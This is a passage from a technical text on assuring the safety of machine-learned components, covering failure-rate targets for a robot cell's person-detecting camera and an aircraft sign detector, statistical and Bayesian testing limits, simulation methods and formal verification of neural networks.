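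The same network would meet the limit only if no more than one in 100,000 of its first-frame misses persisted. Lowering the miss rate per frame might not reduce the number of workers overlooked. If retraining removed nine tenths of the misses but left all the persistent ones, the miss rate per frame would fall to a tenth of its previous value, but the network would still overlook just as many workers. Waiting for more frames would not correct the persistent misses while the worker stays on the floor.

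Stopping on a single detection also causes false alarms. If the network wrongly detects a person in one in a thousand empty frames, it produces about ninety false detections an hour. The designers could require several detections before the arm stops, but the system would then miss more people.

### Why test scores do not supply the number

Developers usually describe a classifier by its accuracy, precision and recall on a set of test pictures. Accuracy is the share of all pictures classified correctly, so if 1 per cent of the pictures contain a person, a network that never detects anyone is 99 per cent accurate. Precision is the share of detections that are correct, so it does not count the people the network overlooked. Recall is the share of pictures containing a person in which the network detects one. Recall comes closest to what the designers need, because one minus recall is the miss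 rate per picture.

That miss rate still depends on the mix of pictures. Suppose a network misses 0.1 per cent of standing people and 10 per cent of kneeling people. If a fifth of the people in the test pictures are kneeling, it misses 2.1 per cent overall. In a cell where one person in five hundred is kneeling, the same network misses 0.12 per cent. TR 5469, in the edition from the Bureau of Indian Standards, states that it is appropriate to include extra examples of rare events with serious consequences. These make dangerous weaknesses easier to find, but the measured miss rate then no longer estimates the miss rate in the cell unless engineers weight each kind of picture by how often it occurs there.

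Recall also counts every missed person equally, whether they are at the edge of the cell or within reach of the moving arm. Braband and Schäbe argue that assessors must weight classification errors by importance rather than just count them. They admit this may be difficult with large and complex data. TR 5469 warns that condensing performance into a metric can obscure safety problems, and suggests using several metrics to reveal safety-related misclassifications.

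Engineers can calculate a very small error rate from a statistical model without a very large test, but only by making strong assumptions. Braband and Schäbe give the example of a classifier that sorts objects into two groups by comparing one measured value with a threshold. If the values in each group follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, a formula gives the probability of each kind of error. They call the example academic because it assumes that the true distribution is known. Suppose the camera network gave each picture a single score, and the scores for pictures of people followed a bell curve. A threshold 5.2 standard deviations below their average would produce a miss rate of about 10⁻⁷. If the engineers had overestimated the average by half a standard deviation, the true rate would be about thirteen times higher. The scores might also stop following the bell curve that far from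 the average, and there would be almost no data to check whether they did.

### An aircraft warning system

In *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, Pai (2025) derives a limit on model errors per image from a system's safety target. The system detects No Entry signs while an aircraft taxis and warns the pilots when they approach a restricted area. A neural network examines images from a forward-facing camera, and a fixed rule then determines whether the network has detected a sign. The system can also apply the brakes, but Pai considers only the warning.

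The target comes from an earlier safety assessment by Dmitriev and colleagues, who classed a failed warning as minor because the pilots also look for the signs. Aviation guidance allows a minor failure at most 10⁻³ times per flight hour. A fault tree assigned 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight to missed signs. Halving this figure, to allow for an average of two signs on a four-hour flight, gives a target of 2 × 10⁻⁴ per flight.

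The rule uses twelve images at a time. This number depends on a taxiing speed of up to 30 knots, a detection distance of up to 85 metres, a pilot reaction time of three seconds and braking at up to 6 metres per second squared. At 30 knots, an aircraft covers about 46 metres while the pilot reacts and 20 metres while it brakes. That leaves roughly 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, to detect the sign.

The system confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least six of the twelve images, in any order, so seven misses cause a failure. If p is the chance of a miss in one image and the images are independent, the binomial formula gives the chance of failure:

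P(failure) = Σ C(12, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 7 to i = 12

Here C(12, i) is the number of ways to distribute i misses among twelve images. The calculated chance of failure reaches the target of 2 × 10⁻⁴ when p is about 0.124. Pai limits p to 0.1 to leave a margin, which lowers the chance of failure to about 5 × 10⁻⁵. The network must therefore achieve a recall of at least 90 per cent in testing. Pai calculates that the test needs at least 26,393 independent samples for the chosen statistical tolerance.

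A network that misses one image in ten can apparently support a system that fails once in 5,000 flights. The result depends somewhat on the mathematical model. Dmitriev and colleagues used a Poisson approximation and accepted a miss rate of 0.19 with a threshold of five detections. Under the binomial formula, that combination has a failure probability of about 4 × 10⁻⁴, twice the target.

The assumption that misses are independent across images matters far more. Suppose the network misses one sign in ten in all twelve images, perhaps because the sign is faded, and never misses the others. It would meet the requirement of 0.1 per image but fail to confirm 10 per cent of signs, which is 500 times the target. For the robot cell, the same rule and formula would permit a miss rate of almost 4 per cent per frame, even though a few persistent misses could break the limit of one entry in ten million.

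Pai acknowledges that successive images are correlated and that the network's responses to them are not independent. The paper defends the independence assumption for setting requirements but rules it out for verifying that a system meets them. Verification must use realistic, correlated data and must also cover the target for the whole component. This is a reasonable defence of the method as a design tool, but Pai also describes the derived requirements as a tolerable worst case, because random behaviour lies between a network that is always right and one that is always wrong. The faded signs contradict this, since the network meets the per-image limit and still misses the system target by a wide margin. Evidence of safety has to come from tests on complete approaches to a sign.

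Pai's calculation also assumes that the camera works and is correctly calibrated, that the data arrive uncorrupted and in order, and that nothing in view resembles a No Entry sign. It considers only situations with a sign present and leaves out false alarms, which Pai says makes the requirements too optimistic. It also assumes a constant miss probability, so the figure holds only while the mix of images stays the same.

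### Whether a deterministic model can have a failure probability

Engineers can freeze a trained network so that it always gives the same output for the same picture. Safety engineers disagree about whether a probability of failure is meaningful for such a deterministic network.

Those who accept that deterministic software can have a probability of failure attribute the randomness to the inputs it receives. Pai defines the probability of failure as the total probability of the inputs that the model gets wrong. The network that cannot recognise kneeling workers therefore has a failure probability, even though nothing inside it is random. Littlewood also attributed the randomness to the environment in *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)* (2015), part of a mailing-list debate with the engineer Nick Tudor. Littlewood suggested speaking of the reliability of the software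 and its environment as a pair. Tudor agreed that the environment is random but denied that the software therefore has a reliability.

The best practical argument for a failure probability comes from nuclear power. *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2022) cites the software-based primary protection system at the Sizewell B reactor, which was required to fail on no more than one demand in a thousand. Statistical testing eventually showed with high confidence that it met this requirement. A 1997 committee of the National Academies acknowledged the controversy but concluded that including software failures in a nuclear plant's risk assessment is better than ignoring them. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2013) sponsored research on how to include them.

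Aviation applies failure rates to hardware but relies on disciplined development for software. Its software standard, DO-178C, states that engineers cannot quantify the likelihood of a software error as they can that of a random hardware failure. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) quotes this passage and a similar warning in the American military standard MIL-STD-882E.

Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, argue for rigorous development, supported where practicable by mathematical proof that a program meets its requirements. A long record of success can create false confidence when the software retains information from earlier runs or depends on a condition that nobody thought to test. In one of their examples, a program that cannot handle 29 February starts on 1 March 2016, runs for 35,040 hours without failure, and fails on 29 February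 2020. In another, a counter works 65,535 times and fails on the next run. They also point to almost thirty years of airline service in which no passenger aircraft was lost because software developed to DO-178B or its successor failed to implement its requirements correctly.

Ladkin (2022) replies in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process* that both examples break the rules of the method. Engineers must define what counts as one trial, make each trial independent of the earlier ones and test in the conditions of use. The counter breaks the second rule because its value carries over from run to run. The leap-year program depends on the date, so four years without a 29 February do not represent the conditions of use. Littlewood and Strigini add that citing decades of safe flight is itself a statistical argument, and that Daniels and Tudor have not shown that the standard caused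 the good record. But they agree that nobody can demonstrate extremely low failure rates, such as 10⁻⁹, before a system enters service.

Ladkin's reply is correct, but it requires engineers to know every condition that affects the result. This is harder with a camera than with a program that depends on the date. Low sun might dazzle the lens for one week each autumn, and a test that ended in August would miss it. The objection about retained information is weaker, because a frozen network that classifies each frame separately retains nothing between frames. Daniels and Tudor themselves accept that the statistical assumptions may hold for a simple interlock that stores nothing between runs.

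A learned model also needs a failure probability more than conventional software does, because rigorous development is a weaker alternative for it. Rigorous development can show that a program meets its written requirements, but a neural network that processes camera images largely lacks them. Daniels and Tudor describe requirements as the weak link even in conventional avionics. They note that in the two Boeing 737 MAX accidents, the flight-control software did what its requirements specified, and the requirements were unsafe.

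It also needs disciplined development. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, warns that techniques designed for random hardware failures do not help engineers find the design faults that cause systematic failures. The owners of the robot cell could not learn from a measured miss rate that kneeling causes the misses. Pai expects aviation rules to require both numerical targets and rigorous development for learned components.

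If the randomness comes from the inputs, a limit on model errors has to specify those inputs. For the robot cell, it has to state the operating domain, which is the range of conditions in which the camera is meant to work, such as lighting, clothing and posture. It also has to state the operational profile, which is how often each condition occurs. The designers can then require the system to miss no more than one entry in ten million under that profile.

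## Testing whether the failure rate is low enough

The robot cell's camera system must miss no more than one entry in ten million. The direct way to test this is to have people walk into the cell while the arm is still and count how often the system fails to give the stop command. A test without misses is stronger evidence when it includes more entries and when those entries more closely resemble the ones in daily work.

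### Counting trials without a failure

Suppose the system misses each entry with the same probability p, whatever happened on earlier entries. It then completes n entries without a miss with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers often ask for 95 per cent confidence, which means that a system no better than the limit would pass at most one time in twenty:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

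Showing that p is below 0.001 therefore takes 2,995 trials without a failure. For 99 per cent confidence, the 3 in this rule becomes about 4.6. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, give 4,602 demands for the same limit. They assume that the testers recognise every failure and report no false ones, and that each test case is as likely to come up in the test as in real use.

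A test can also allow one failure. The chance of at most one failure is (1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, which falls to 5 per cent at about 4.7/p trials. Testers have to fix the number of permitted failures in advance. If they extend the test after every failure until the total looks acceptable, a bad system gets several chances to pass.

For the camera's limit of 10⁻⁷, the rule requires 30 million entries without a miss. At ten entries an hour, one cell running day and night would take about 340 years, and a cell running 2,000 hours a year would take almost 1,500. A test that permits one miss needs 47 million entries, or 540 years of continuous operation.

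Many systems that meet the limit would fail this test. If the true miss rate is a third of the limit, the system has only a 37 per cent chance of completing 30 million entries without a miss. A system with a tenth of the permitted miss rate would still fail about one time in four. To have a 95 per cent chance of passing, a system needs a miss rate almost sixty times lower than the limit.

### Fleets and simulators

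A manufacturer can shorten the test by running many cells at once. A hundred cells working day and night would collect 30 million entries in 3.4 years, and a thousand would do so in about four months, provided they all use the same frozen network in similar surroundings. Similarly, a maker of self-driving cars would have to drive them 275 million miles without a fatal accident to show with 95 per cent confidence that they have such accidents no more often than American drivers do. Strigini (2021) converts this to 12.5 years of continuous driving by a hundred cars at 25 miles an hour.

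The workers in those cells need protection before the evidence is complete. The owner can use a conventional laser scanner to stop the arm while the camera only records what it would have done. The scanner also records each crossing it detects, so people need to review only the crossings where the camera detected nobody. An entry that both devices miss, however, will not appear in the record.

Simulation saves far more time. A computer that generates and classifies one entry per second would finish 30 million in about 347 days, and a hundred computers would need three and a half days. The saving is greatest for systems that rarely have to act. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a program that must have a probability of failure of no more than 10⁻⁹ in ten hours. The expected test time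 is 1.14 million years if the program receives ten inputs a second, but 16 days if it receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second. The reactor's emergency trip resembles the second case. Butler and Finelli caution that slower systems usually do more computing per input, and that checking an answer often takes longer than producing it.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, observe that once computers make very long simulated tests practical, the doubt is about the test equipment and the means of judging each result. If the simulator never draws low sunlight on a dirty lens, 30 million simulated entries will not test that case. Engineers can reproduce real entries in the simulator and compare the network's decisions on the real and simulated versions, but the 3/p rule applies to this comparison too. Three thousand matching pairs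 show only that the decisions differ in fewer than about one entry in a thousand, and that bound is ten thousand times the camera's limit.

### Why a clean record supports only a claim of about its own length

Butler and Finelli examined whether flight-control software could be shown to be reliable enough without a very long test. They expected a test at the 10⁻⁹ per hour limit to take 114 years, even with 10,000 units running at once. They concluded that it is infeasible to establish failure rates below 10⁻⁷ per hour, which they called ultrareliable. The robot cell's limit of 10⁻⁶ per hour is in the range they called moderate, from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻³, so this conclusion does not apply to it. However, a single cell still could not complete the 3 million hours of testing required.

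They also tested whether developers could find and repair faults, then extrapolate the improvement. In one experimental program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to below 0.001 as programmers removed six faults. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the aviation target, and finding the last would take about 340,000 years of testing.

*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reports similar diminishing returns in a command and control system. Between the system's 40th and 130th failures, total testing time increased almost twelvefold, but the estimated mean time to the next failure increased less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, and each later repair removes a smaller part of the remaining risk. In some large systems, about a third of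 the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of execution.

Their best-known result concerns software that has run for a time t₀ without failing. Suppose the observer initially considers every failure rate equally likely. After the clean run, the chance of surviving a further time t is:

P(no failure for a further time t) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After one year without a failure, the chance of surviving another year is one half, and the chance of surviving ten more is one in eleven. A 95 per cent chance of surviving the coming year would require 19 years without a failure. These figures depend on how the observer represents ignorance, but Littlewood and Strigini point out that this choice cannot make up a difference of several orders of magnitude. An observer who wants a median time to failure of a million hours but will test for only a thousand must essentially believe the million-hour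 figure before testing starts.

A good development process is not enough by itself to justify that belief. If a method has succeeded in all n of its previous projects, and the observer had no opinion of it beforehand, the expected chance of success in the next project is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes in ten projects, the next one still has a one-in-twelve chance of failure. This assumes the projects are alike, which is doubtful when a company moves from programming limit switches to training neural networks.

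Readers often took the 1993 paper to set a universal limit of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ failures per demand. Littlewood and Strigini rejected this reading in 2011, calling it absurd to claim the same limits for all systems. How low a failure rate engineers can show depends on the system, the evidence they can collect about it and what they know about similar systems.

### Adding what engineers knew beforehand

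Bayesian statistics lets engineers combine test results with earlier knowledge. They start with a prior, which describes how likely they consider each possible failure rate, and revise it as results arrive. Few engineers can justify a complete prior, so conservative Bayesian inference requires only part of one, such as 90 per cent confidence that the rate is below a certain value. It then finds the least favourable conclusion that any prior consistent with this statement would produce.

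That conclusion is demanding before any testing. If an expert has confidence 1 − x that the failure probability is below y, the remaining probability x might apply to a system that always fails, so the expert must accept an overall failure probability of x + y − xy. Bishop and colleagues calculate that the expert would need 99.91 per cent confidence that the true value is below 10⁻⁴ to claim 10⁻³.

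Strigini (2025) gives an example that applies directly to the camera. Suppose an argument for a failure probability of 10⁻⁷ has a 90 per cent chance of being right, and the failure probability is 10⁻² if the argument is wrong. The average failure probability is then about 10⁻³, almost entirely because of the 10 per cent chance that the argument is wrong. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, cite the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as reminders that costly safety assessments can be badly wrong.

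A short run of tests without a failure removes much of this pessimism. In one of the 2011 examples, an expert is 99 per cent confident that the failure probability is below 0.0005. The worst-case average falls from 0.0105 before testing to 0.00057 after 50 failure-free demands. However, it can never fall below 0.0005, because the expert has not stated any belief about lower values.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, extended the method to answer how much testing a given prior belief can save. Let p be the limit to demonstrate, ε a stricter engineering goal, and θ the confidence before testing that the system meets this goal. After n trials without a failure, the confidence that the failure probability is below p is at least:

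θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

The least favourable prior places all the doubt just above p, where testing has most difficulty exposing it, and all the favourable belief at ε. For 95 per cent confidence, the number of trials is approximately:

n ≈ ln[19(1 − θ)/θ] / (p − ε)

For a self-driving car that must match human drivers, with a goal a hundred times stricter, Zhao and colleagues obtain 69 million fatality-free miles if θ is 0.9, and 476 million if θ is 0.1. Classical statistics requires 275 million. With the camera's limit of 10⁻⁷ and a goal of 10⁻⁹, the same formula gives these results:

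| Belief before testing that the miss rate is at most 10⁻⁹ | Entries without a miss | One cell working day and night |
|---|---|---|
| None stated (classical test) | 30 million | 340 years |
| 90 per cent | 7.5 million | 86 years |
| 10 per cent | 52 million | 590 years |

The belief shortens the test only if θ is above about one half. Even if the owner of the cell is already 90 per cent sure that the camera is a hundred times better than necessary, the test takes 86 years. Zhao and colleagues suggest that such confidence could come from a simple, conventionally verified safety subsystem behind the learned one, but a network working alone has no such subsystem.

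Specifying only part of a prior belief can also make the test longer. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) compares a complete prior, in which all failure probabilities are equally likely, with a partial description of the same prior using three intervals. To claim about a 99 per cent chance that the next 46 demands will all succeed, an assessor needs 4,602 failure-free demands with the complete prior and 46,861 with the partial one. After one failure, the totals rise to 9,229 and 52,320. The shorter test depends on details of the prior that the assessor may be unable to defend.

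### Claiming safety for a limited period

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, propose that an owner who cannot establish a permanent failure rate may still be able to show that a mishap is unlikely during the next stage of operation. If that stage passes without a mishap, the owner can use that record to help justify a longer or larger stage.

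The calculation can start from a belief θ that the system has no dangerous faults at all. If its failure probability is instead some unknown x, the chance of getting through m further trials after n clean ones is:

[θ + (1 − θ)(1 − x)ⁿ⁺ᵐ] / [θ + (1 − θ)(1 − x)ⁿ]

The assessor uses the value of x that makes this chance smallest. With θ at 0.9, the chance of another clean run is at least 97 per cent for a run of the same length and at least 94 per cent for one five times as long. With θ at 0.5, the chance for a run of the same length is at least 83 per cent.

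Suppose one cell has worked for a year without a miss and the owner wants to run five cells next year. Given the 90 per cent belief, the chance that any of them misses an entry that year is at most 6 per cent. If one miss in a hundred is fatal and the owner stops every cell after the first miss, the risk of death is at most about 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ per cell for the year. The method can keep the risk of a trial period within known bounds, but this bound is too high because it is six times the share that the designers allotted to the arm.

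As a fleet grows, it also reaches the number of entries covered by the claim in less calendar time. Bishop and colleagues therefore calculate how quickly a fleet can expand at a fixed level of risk. They expect the approach to be easiest for vehicles with limited tasks in protected places, such as a self-moving crane in a factory. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes this kind of staged deployment as a way to contain risk early while safe operation tightens the predictions.

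Being 90 per cent confident that a system has no faults is plausible for a short program that compares a temperature with a limit, especially if engineers have formally verified it, but not for a camera network that is known to miss 1 per cent of frames. With such a network, the owner could apply that confidence only to the complete safety function, if a simpler system backs up the network.

### Methods made for learned models

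The methods so far treat the system as a black box that passes or fails each trial. Researchers have also tried to get more information from each test of a learned model, which engineers can easily run on many variations of the same picture.

Dividing the conditions of use into situations and testing each one separately makes the rare, difficult ones easier to test. If situation i occurs with frequency wᵢ and the model fails in it with probability pᵢ, the overall failure probability is the sum of wᵢpᵢ. Suppose one entry in 500 is by a kneeling worker, and the designers give kneeling entries half of the 10⁻⁷ limit. The model may then miss at most one kneeling worker in 40,000, which takes about 120,000 kneeling trials to show. Testers can stage these trials instead of waiting for them to occur among 60 million ordinary entries. Upright entries make up almost all the traffic and have only the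 other half of the limit, so they still need 60 million trials.

*CUBICS* (2026) applies this idea to safety-relevant learned components. It estimates a failure probability for each situation and updates it using subjective logic, which tracks how much evidence supports each probability. This reveals gaps in the evidence, because a situation with few trials keeps a high uncertainty even if the network passed them all.

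Zhao, Dong, Huang and colleagues divide the possible inputs much more finely, into cells so small that every picture in one cell should receive the same label. For each cell, engineers estimate how often real inputs fall into it, which is its share of the operational profile. They also estimate local robustness by testing many slightly altered pictures and counting how many the network misclassifies. Multiplying each cell's frequency by its fraction of errors and adding up the results gives the probability that the network misclassifies a random input.

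This makes good use of scarce labelled pictures, since one label covers a whole neighbourhood. Its weakness is that some entries may fall between neighbourhoods. Suppose engineers map 10,000 entries, then find that 10,000 new ones all resemble something on the map. By the 3/p rule, up to three entries in 10,000 might still fall outside it. If the engineers cautiously assume the network fails on those, the upper bound on its failure rate is 3,000 times the camera's limit, however robust the network is elsewhere.

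Importance sampling deals with dangerous conditions that engineers already know about. They generate these conditions more often than they occur in use and give each resulting failure a correspondingly smaller weight. For example, suppose one entry in a million is by a kneeling worker in low sunlight, and the network misses a tenth of these workers. This combination alone contributes 10⁻⁷ to the failure probability, but ordinary testing would reveal it about once in ten million entries. If a simulator makes it half of 1,000 trials, the network will miss about 50 workers. Each miss has a weight of 10⁻⁶/0.5, so the estimate is:

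50 × (2 × 10⁻⁶) / 1,000 = 10⁻⁷

A thousand trials give this part of the failure probability to within roughly 15 per cent. But if the combination really occurs once in 100,000 entries, the estimate is ten times too low. The other 500 trials show only that the network misses fewer than about 0.6 per cent of people in all the remaining conditions.

When engineers do not know which conditions are dangerous, they can search in stages. Subset simulation starts with random scenes and keeps the 10% in which the network's detection score for a person is lowest. It varies those scenes and repeats the selection until the network misses people. If this takes seven stages, the estimated probability of a miss is about 0.1⁷, or 10⁻⁷, and the search may need only several thousand simulated scenes. The search can overlook a separate weakness if scores do not fall gradually in scenes near that weakness. Rare-event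 methods are valuable for finding failures and comparing designs, but a low failure estimate is only as reliable as the simulator and the search.

### How the estimate goes wrong

If the network always fails in some condition that the testers left out, it can meet a limit of 10⁻⁷ only if that condition occurs no more than once in ten million entries. Engineers can look for differences between the test pictures and pictures recorded in the cell by training a second, simple classifier to tell them apart. If it does better than guessing, the two sets differ, and the features it relies on may show how. This check detects frequent differences much more easily than rare ones, such as a condition that occurs for one week each autumn.

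A test that repeats the same cases contains fewer independent trials than its size suggests. If a miss depends mainly on a worker's build or clothes, thirty million entries by the same hundred workers are not thirty million independent trials. If the system misses none of those workers, the test shows only that it would persistently overlook fewer than about 3 per cent of similar workers. Consecutive video frames cause the same problem on a smaller scale. Engineers can detect the problem by grouping the results by worker, shift and camera, and checking whether misses cluster in a few groups more than chance would explain. If there are no misses, they must judge independence from how they collected the data. Salako and Muhammad cite work showing that small departures from independence can significantly affect the result.

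Labeling errors can hide real failures or create false ones. If reviewers notice only half of the entries the network missed, the test has to be twice as long. It is more dangerous if reviewers overlook the same people as the network, such as a worker crouching in shadow, because more testing never exposes that error. If one entry in 10,000 is wrongly labeled as a miss, 30 million entries produce 3,000 false failures, and reviewers may become too ready to dismiss a real one. Testers can measure how many misses the reviewers find by planting known entries among the recordings.

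Repeated testing can also make a pass less reliable as evidence. Suppose developers try ten versions of the network, each with a failure rate exactly at the limit, on separate tests that each version has a 5 per cent chance of passing. The chance that at least one passes is about 40 per cent. If the developers reuse one test set, they also gradually fit the network to its pictures. A sign of this is that a version does well on the old set but worse on a fresh one. To avoid this, the assessor can use a final test set that the developers have never seen, and use it only once.

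After a failure, developers may want to retrain the network and start a new count. Salako and Muhammad cite earlier work showing that it is more cautious to keep the failure in the record and assume that the repair changed nothing. Even this assumption may be too optimistic, because the retrained network could be worse than the old one. Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that a bad repair can increase unreliability without limit.

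In the formula that Zhao and colleagues derived for new versions, the value of old evidence depends on how sure engineers are that the new version is no worse. Suppose they held the 90 per cent prior belief described above and the first network passed 7.5 million entries. If they are 99 per cent sure that the new version is no worse, it needs about 2 million further entries. If they are only 80 per cent sure, it needs about 19 million, more than twice as many as the first network.

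The same reasoning applies to distribution shift, when the network stays the same but its surroundings change. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives the example of a vehicle that moves to a somewhat easier environment and completes 200 scenarios there without failure. Adding 1,000 earlier failure-free scenarios from the old environment raises confidence that the failure probability is below 0.001 only from 84 to 90 per cent. A camera that moves to another workshop therefore needs new trials there. Owners also have to monitor for gradual changes in the original workshop during operation.

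### When the failure probability cannot be assessed

Whether engineers can assess a failure probability depends on the limit they have to show. They might establish with 95 per cent confidence that the camera misses fewer than one entry in a thousand by staging 2,995 varied entries, which takes about 300 hours at ten an hour. They cannot establish one in ten million in the same way. A practical test therefore starts from a stated limit and confidence level, and asks four questions:

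1. Can the engineers define a trial, the operating domain and the frequency of each condition well enough that plausible errors would not push the result over the limit?
2. Can they obtain enough independent trials from those conditions, using the final version, before people depend on it?
3. Can they recognise failures reliably, and have they measured how many they overlook?
4. If they rely on a prior belief, a simulator or robustness results to reduce the number of trials, do they have separate evidence that would convince a sceptical assessor?

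If the answer to any of the first three questions is no, or if the engineers need such a reduction and cannot justify it, they should treat the failure probability as impossible to assess by testing at that limit. Formal verification may still provide an answer for some models by proving how they behave across a range of inputs. If a network missed 30 people in 10,000 representative entries, however, testing has measured its failure probability and shown that it is too high.

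Engineers should try to measure a system's failure rate before deciding that they can't. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argues that this is possible in at least one meaningful case, though unlikely to be practical in every case. Where it is possible, a company that only follows a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

The amount of testing needed differs greatly between functions that act rarely and those that act often. The following table applies the 95 per cent rule to the upper limit of each SIL. The 95 per cent figure does not come from IEC 61508, which does not specify the confidence required in its failure rates, as Bishop and colleagues noted in 2011.

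| Level | Rarely needed: demands without a failure | Often needed: hours without a dangerous failure | One installation working day and night |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 29 | 300,000 | 34 years |
| SIL 2 | 299 | 3 million | 340 years |
| SIL 3 | 2,995 | 30 million | 3,400 years |
| SIL 4 | 29,956 | 300 million | 34,000 years |

For a rarely needed function such as the reactor's trip, testing alone can be enough at SIL 1 and SIL 2 if engineers can reproduce the demands realistically. They can replay a slow temperature rise to a learned model in seconds, but the test set must include lost coolant, broken agitators and the other causes in realistic proportions. Testing alone can be enough at SIL 3 only with an exceptionally well-tested simulator, because if the simulator omits a cause of one demand in a thousand, failures on those demands could be enough to reach the SIL 3 limit.

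Nuclear practice suggests similar limits. The protection software at Sizewell B was originally limited to one failure in 10,000 demands, later relaxed to one in 1,000. Experts could not agree that the evidence supported the stricter figure, so the plant's safety case came to rely more on a simpler secondary system. British nuclear guidance that Littlewood and Strigini cited in 1993 allowed no claim better than 10⁻⁴ for safety-critical software, which rules out SIL 4. IEC 61508 is less consistent. According to Daniels and Tudor, its software part highly recommends probabilistic testing at SIL 4, but another part states that very high reliability is difficult to show this way.

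For functions that act often or continuously, testing alone is realistic only at SIL 1, and then usually with a fleet. A hundred installations could collect the 300,000 hours in about four months. At SIL 2 they would need to run the same frozen model for 3.4 years, which few manufacturers could do before selling it, and SIL 3 and SIL 4 are out of reach. The robot cell needs SIL 2, so its designers need other evidence or a different division of the work. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) gives the usual engineering answer, which is that a component with only weak assurance generally needs another to compensate for it, such as a guard that performs strongly assured checks while the system runs.

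## Proving or exhaustively checking what the model does

Testing leaves some inputs untried, however long it runs. Formal verification treats a trained network as a fixed formula and tries to prove that its output stays within stated limits for every input in a region. A program called a verifier takes the network, the region and the limits, and returns either a proof or a counterexample (an input whose output falls outside the limits), unless it fails to reach an answer in the time allowed.

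### Bounds through a small network

Suppose the reactor's controller were a network with two inputs and three neurons. The inputs are x, how far the temperature is above its target, and r, how fast it is rising, both scaled from 0 to 1. The output y is the change in coolant flow. The engineers want to prove that y is never negative in this range, so that the controller never reduces cooling while the reactor is hot and heating up. Two of the neurons replace negative values with zero, a common design known as ReLU:

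a = max(0, x + r)

b = max(0, x − r)

y = a − b + 0.5

Interval bound propagation carries a lowest and a highest possible value through the network:

1. x and r both lie between 0 and 1.
2. x + r lies between 0 and 2, and so does a.
3. x − r lies between −1 and 1, so b lies between 0 and 1.
4. y is at least 0 − 1 + 0.5 = −0.5 and at most 2 − 0 + 0.5 = 2.5.

The lower bound is negative, so the method fails to prove the rule, even though the rule is true and the real minimum of y is 0.5. The bounds are loose because the method lets a and b vary separately, although both depend on the same inputs. The neuron b reaches 1 only when x is 1 and r is 0, and then a is 1 rather than 0. In a deeper network, each layer starts from ranges that are already too wide, so the looseness usually grows.

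Splitting the region tightens the bounds. If x lies between 0 and 0.5, b is at most 0.5 and y is at least 0. If x lies between 0.5 and 1, a is at least 0.5, b is at most 1, and y is again at least 0. Together, these results prove the rule. But halving the range of every input gives 32 regions for a five-input network, and halving the range of every pixel value in a small 52-by-52-pixel colour image gives 2⁸¹¹² regions. Verifiers can also split on whether each ReLU neuron passes its value on or outputs zero, but 300 neurons have up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations.

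A verifier can often avoid splitting by carrying formulas instead of numbers. Here a always equals x + r, and b never exceeds the straight line (x − r + 1)/2. Therefore:

y ≥ (x + r) − (x − r + 1)/2 + 0.5 = 0.5x + 1.5r

This is never negative, which proves the rule in one pass. The leading verifiers combine such linear bounds with splitting.

*Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) notes that exact verification is NP-hard, which means that every known algorithm for it can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Interval bounds are fast, but they sometimes fail to prove properties that are true.

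### What verifiers can handle

Researchers compare verifiers in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports results for seven tools on 25 benchmarks, each a set of related questions. Every question had its own time limit, and the rules capped the total for a benchmark at six hours. A tool gained 10 points for a proof or a valid counterexample and lost 150 for a wrong answer.

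The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 2,575 of about 2,700 problems in the main track, 1,493 with proofs and 1,082 with counterexamples. The table below gives its results on the benchmarks closest to industrial and aerospace use, some of which are from a second track.

| Network's task | Parameters | Inputs | Proved | Counter-example | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
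| Remaining life of an aircraft component | 60,000 to 262,000 | 400 to 800 | 39 | 23 | 0 |
| Steering a taxiing aircraft | 203,000 | 4 | 59 | 1 | 0 |
| Setting power flows in a grid | 4,000 to 680,000 | 22 to 402 | 58 | 5 | 6 |
| Recognising objects from a moving indoor camera | 466,000 to 7.4 million | 5,376 | 94 | 5 | 1 |
| Collins Aerospace's larger network | 1.8 million | 1.2 million | 0 | 6 | 0 |

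Tools have become much better at checking the collision-avoidance networks, which have 300 neurons each. The first attempts took from seconds to days per question, and some never finished. In 2025, three tools answered all 186 questions within a limit of 116 seconds per question. The counterexamples are also useful because each one gives engineers a specific input on which the network breaks a rule.

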